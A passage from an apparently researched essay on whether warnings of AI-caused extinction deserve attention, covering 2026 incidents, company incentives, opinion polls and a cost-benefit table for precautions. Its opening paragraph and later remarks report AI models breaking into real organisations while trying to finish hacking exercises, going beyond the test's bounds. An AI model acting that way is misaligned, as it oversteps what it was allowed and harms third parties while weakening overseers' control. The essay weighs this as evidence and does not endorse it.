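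But the incidents were far from catastrophic. The models were trying to finish hacking exercises and, as far as Anthropic could tell, weren't seeking power or trying to avoid shutdown. People found the intrusions, told the victims and changed the tests. Extinction would require a system that people couldn't stop, and nobody has seen one. Ozone scientists in 1985 had measured the damage that Rowland and Molina had warned about, whereas these incidents are evidence for one of the conditions an AI catastrophe would need.

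### Who gains from fear

Critics often say that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Strict safety rules might also hurt smaller competitors more than the companies that ask for them. Both motives are plausible, so a warning from the head of an AI company, like the ferry owner's, should move a listener very little. This reasoning doesn't apply to everyone who gives the warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Stuart Russell is a university professor.

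The incentive to dismiss warnings about AI is at least as strong as the incentive to issue them. Safety rules and delays cost companies money, and their shareholders lose if a frightened public demands a halt. Sarah Guo, who compared fears about AI with fears about trains, runs a venture capital firm. LeCun was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, which released many of its models for anyone to download and had reason to oppose restrictions on such releases.

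Anthropic has had both kinds of motive at once. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It also thought that Anthropic might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. Critics accuse the company of exaggerating the power of AI, but in this case it gave the public the more reassuring version. Yet in September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and on 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

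Someone who already distrusts the company can explain all of this as self-interest, since alarming statements attract investors and reassuring ones keep regulators away. Statements that go against the speaker's interests, like the toll company's warning about its own bridge, are more useful as evidence. Admitting that Claude had broken into real organisations was embarrassing, so it is better evidence than a speech about the future, though OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier had made it riskier to stay silent.

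### A worried public

Most Americans don't seem to dismiss the danger from AI, though arguments over the dismissal rule tend to assume that most people do. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026, AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

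Neither poll measures how likely people think extinction is. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a 1% risk, and may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or fraud. Telling a pollster that one is worried also takes no effort. Levy's point about make-believe applies here, since many people who say they fear AI presumably still use it every day.

Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that false alarms have led the public to ignore warnings about AI. The people who openly reject such warnings as a class are more often investors, commentators and technologists. They are far fewer, but they have more influence over what companies and governments do.

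### Which versions of the rule survive

Under the screening questions, the claim that AI could cause human extinction deserves investigation. The tournament shows that relevant specialists accept the possibility, even though many of them think it very unlikely. It is debatable whether the warners' smaller predictions have held. Researchers foresaw that systems would do harm in pursuit of narrow tasks, but Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast failed and most of the dated forecasts are still open. If the predictions have held, the claim goes to investigation. If they haven't, the next step is to look for a cheap precaution, and finding one also leads to investigation. There are several, such as outside inspections and keeping hacking tests off the internet. The British institute has already stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests.

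The belief version of the rule partly holds. Someone who has heard only that AI will kill everyone by 2030 can reasonably think this very unlikely. But the record of failed prophecies can't justify 99.9% confidence that the claim is false, and someone who has also heard about the evidence from 2026 should be somewhat less confident. They may still think extinction is improbable, as most of the superforecasters did.

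The attention version holds only for people like the nurse with one free evening, who can leave the subject to METR and others with the access and training to study it. A government can't do that unless it makes sure somebody is studying the danger, and neither can a company that builds the systems. Editors and investors who tell others to ignore the danger should at least have read the best argument that it is real.

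The action version fails for cheap precautions. Whether it holds for expensive ones depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The table shows what a measure would achieve if it removed one hundredth of the risk. It uses the ends of Freitas-Groff's range and the two averages, and counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

| Chance of extinction by 2070 | Average number of deaths | Lives saved by removing 1% of the risk |
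|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.03% | 2.4 million | 24,000 |
| 4% | 320 million | 3.2 million |
| 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion | 13 million |

Even in the top row, a rule that made companies report incidents like those of July 2026 would probably be worth its cost if it removed 1% of the risk. But a long pause in AI development would delay whatever good the technology might do. Suppose a pause held up the new medicine from the earlier example for two years, and 20,000 people died as a result. A pause that removed 1% of the risk would be well worth it if the risk were 4%, and barely worth it if the risk were 0.03%. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the delay would kill more people than the pause saved, unless the pause removed at least 2.5% of the risk.
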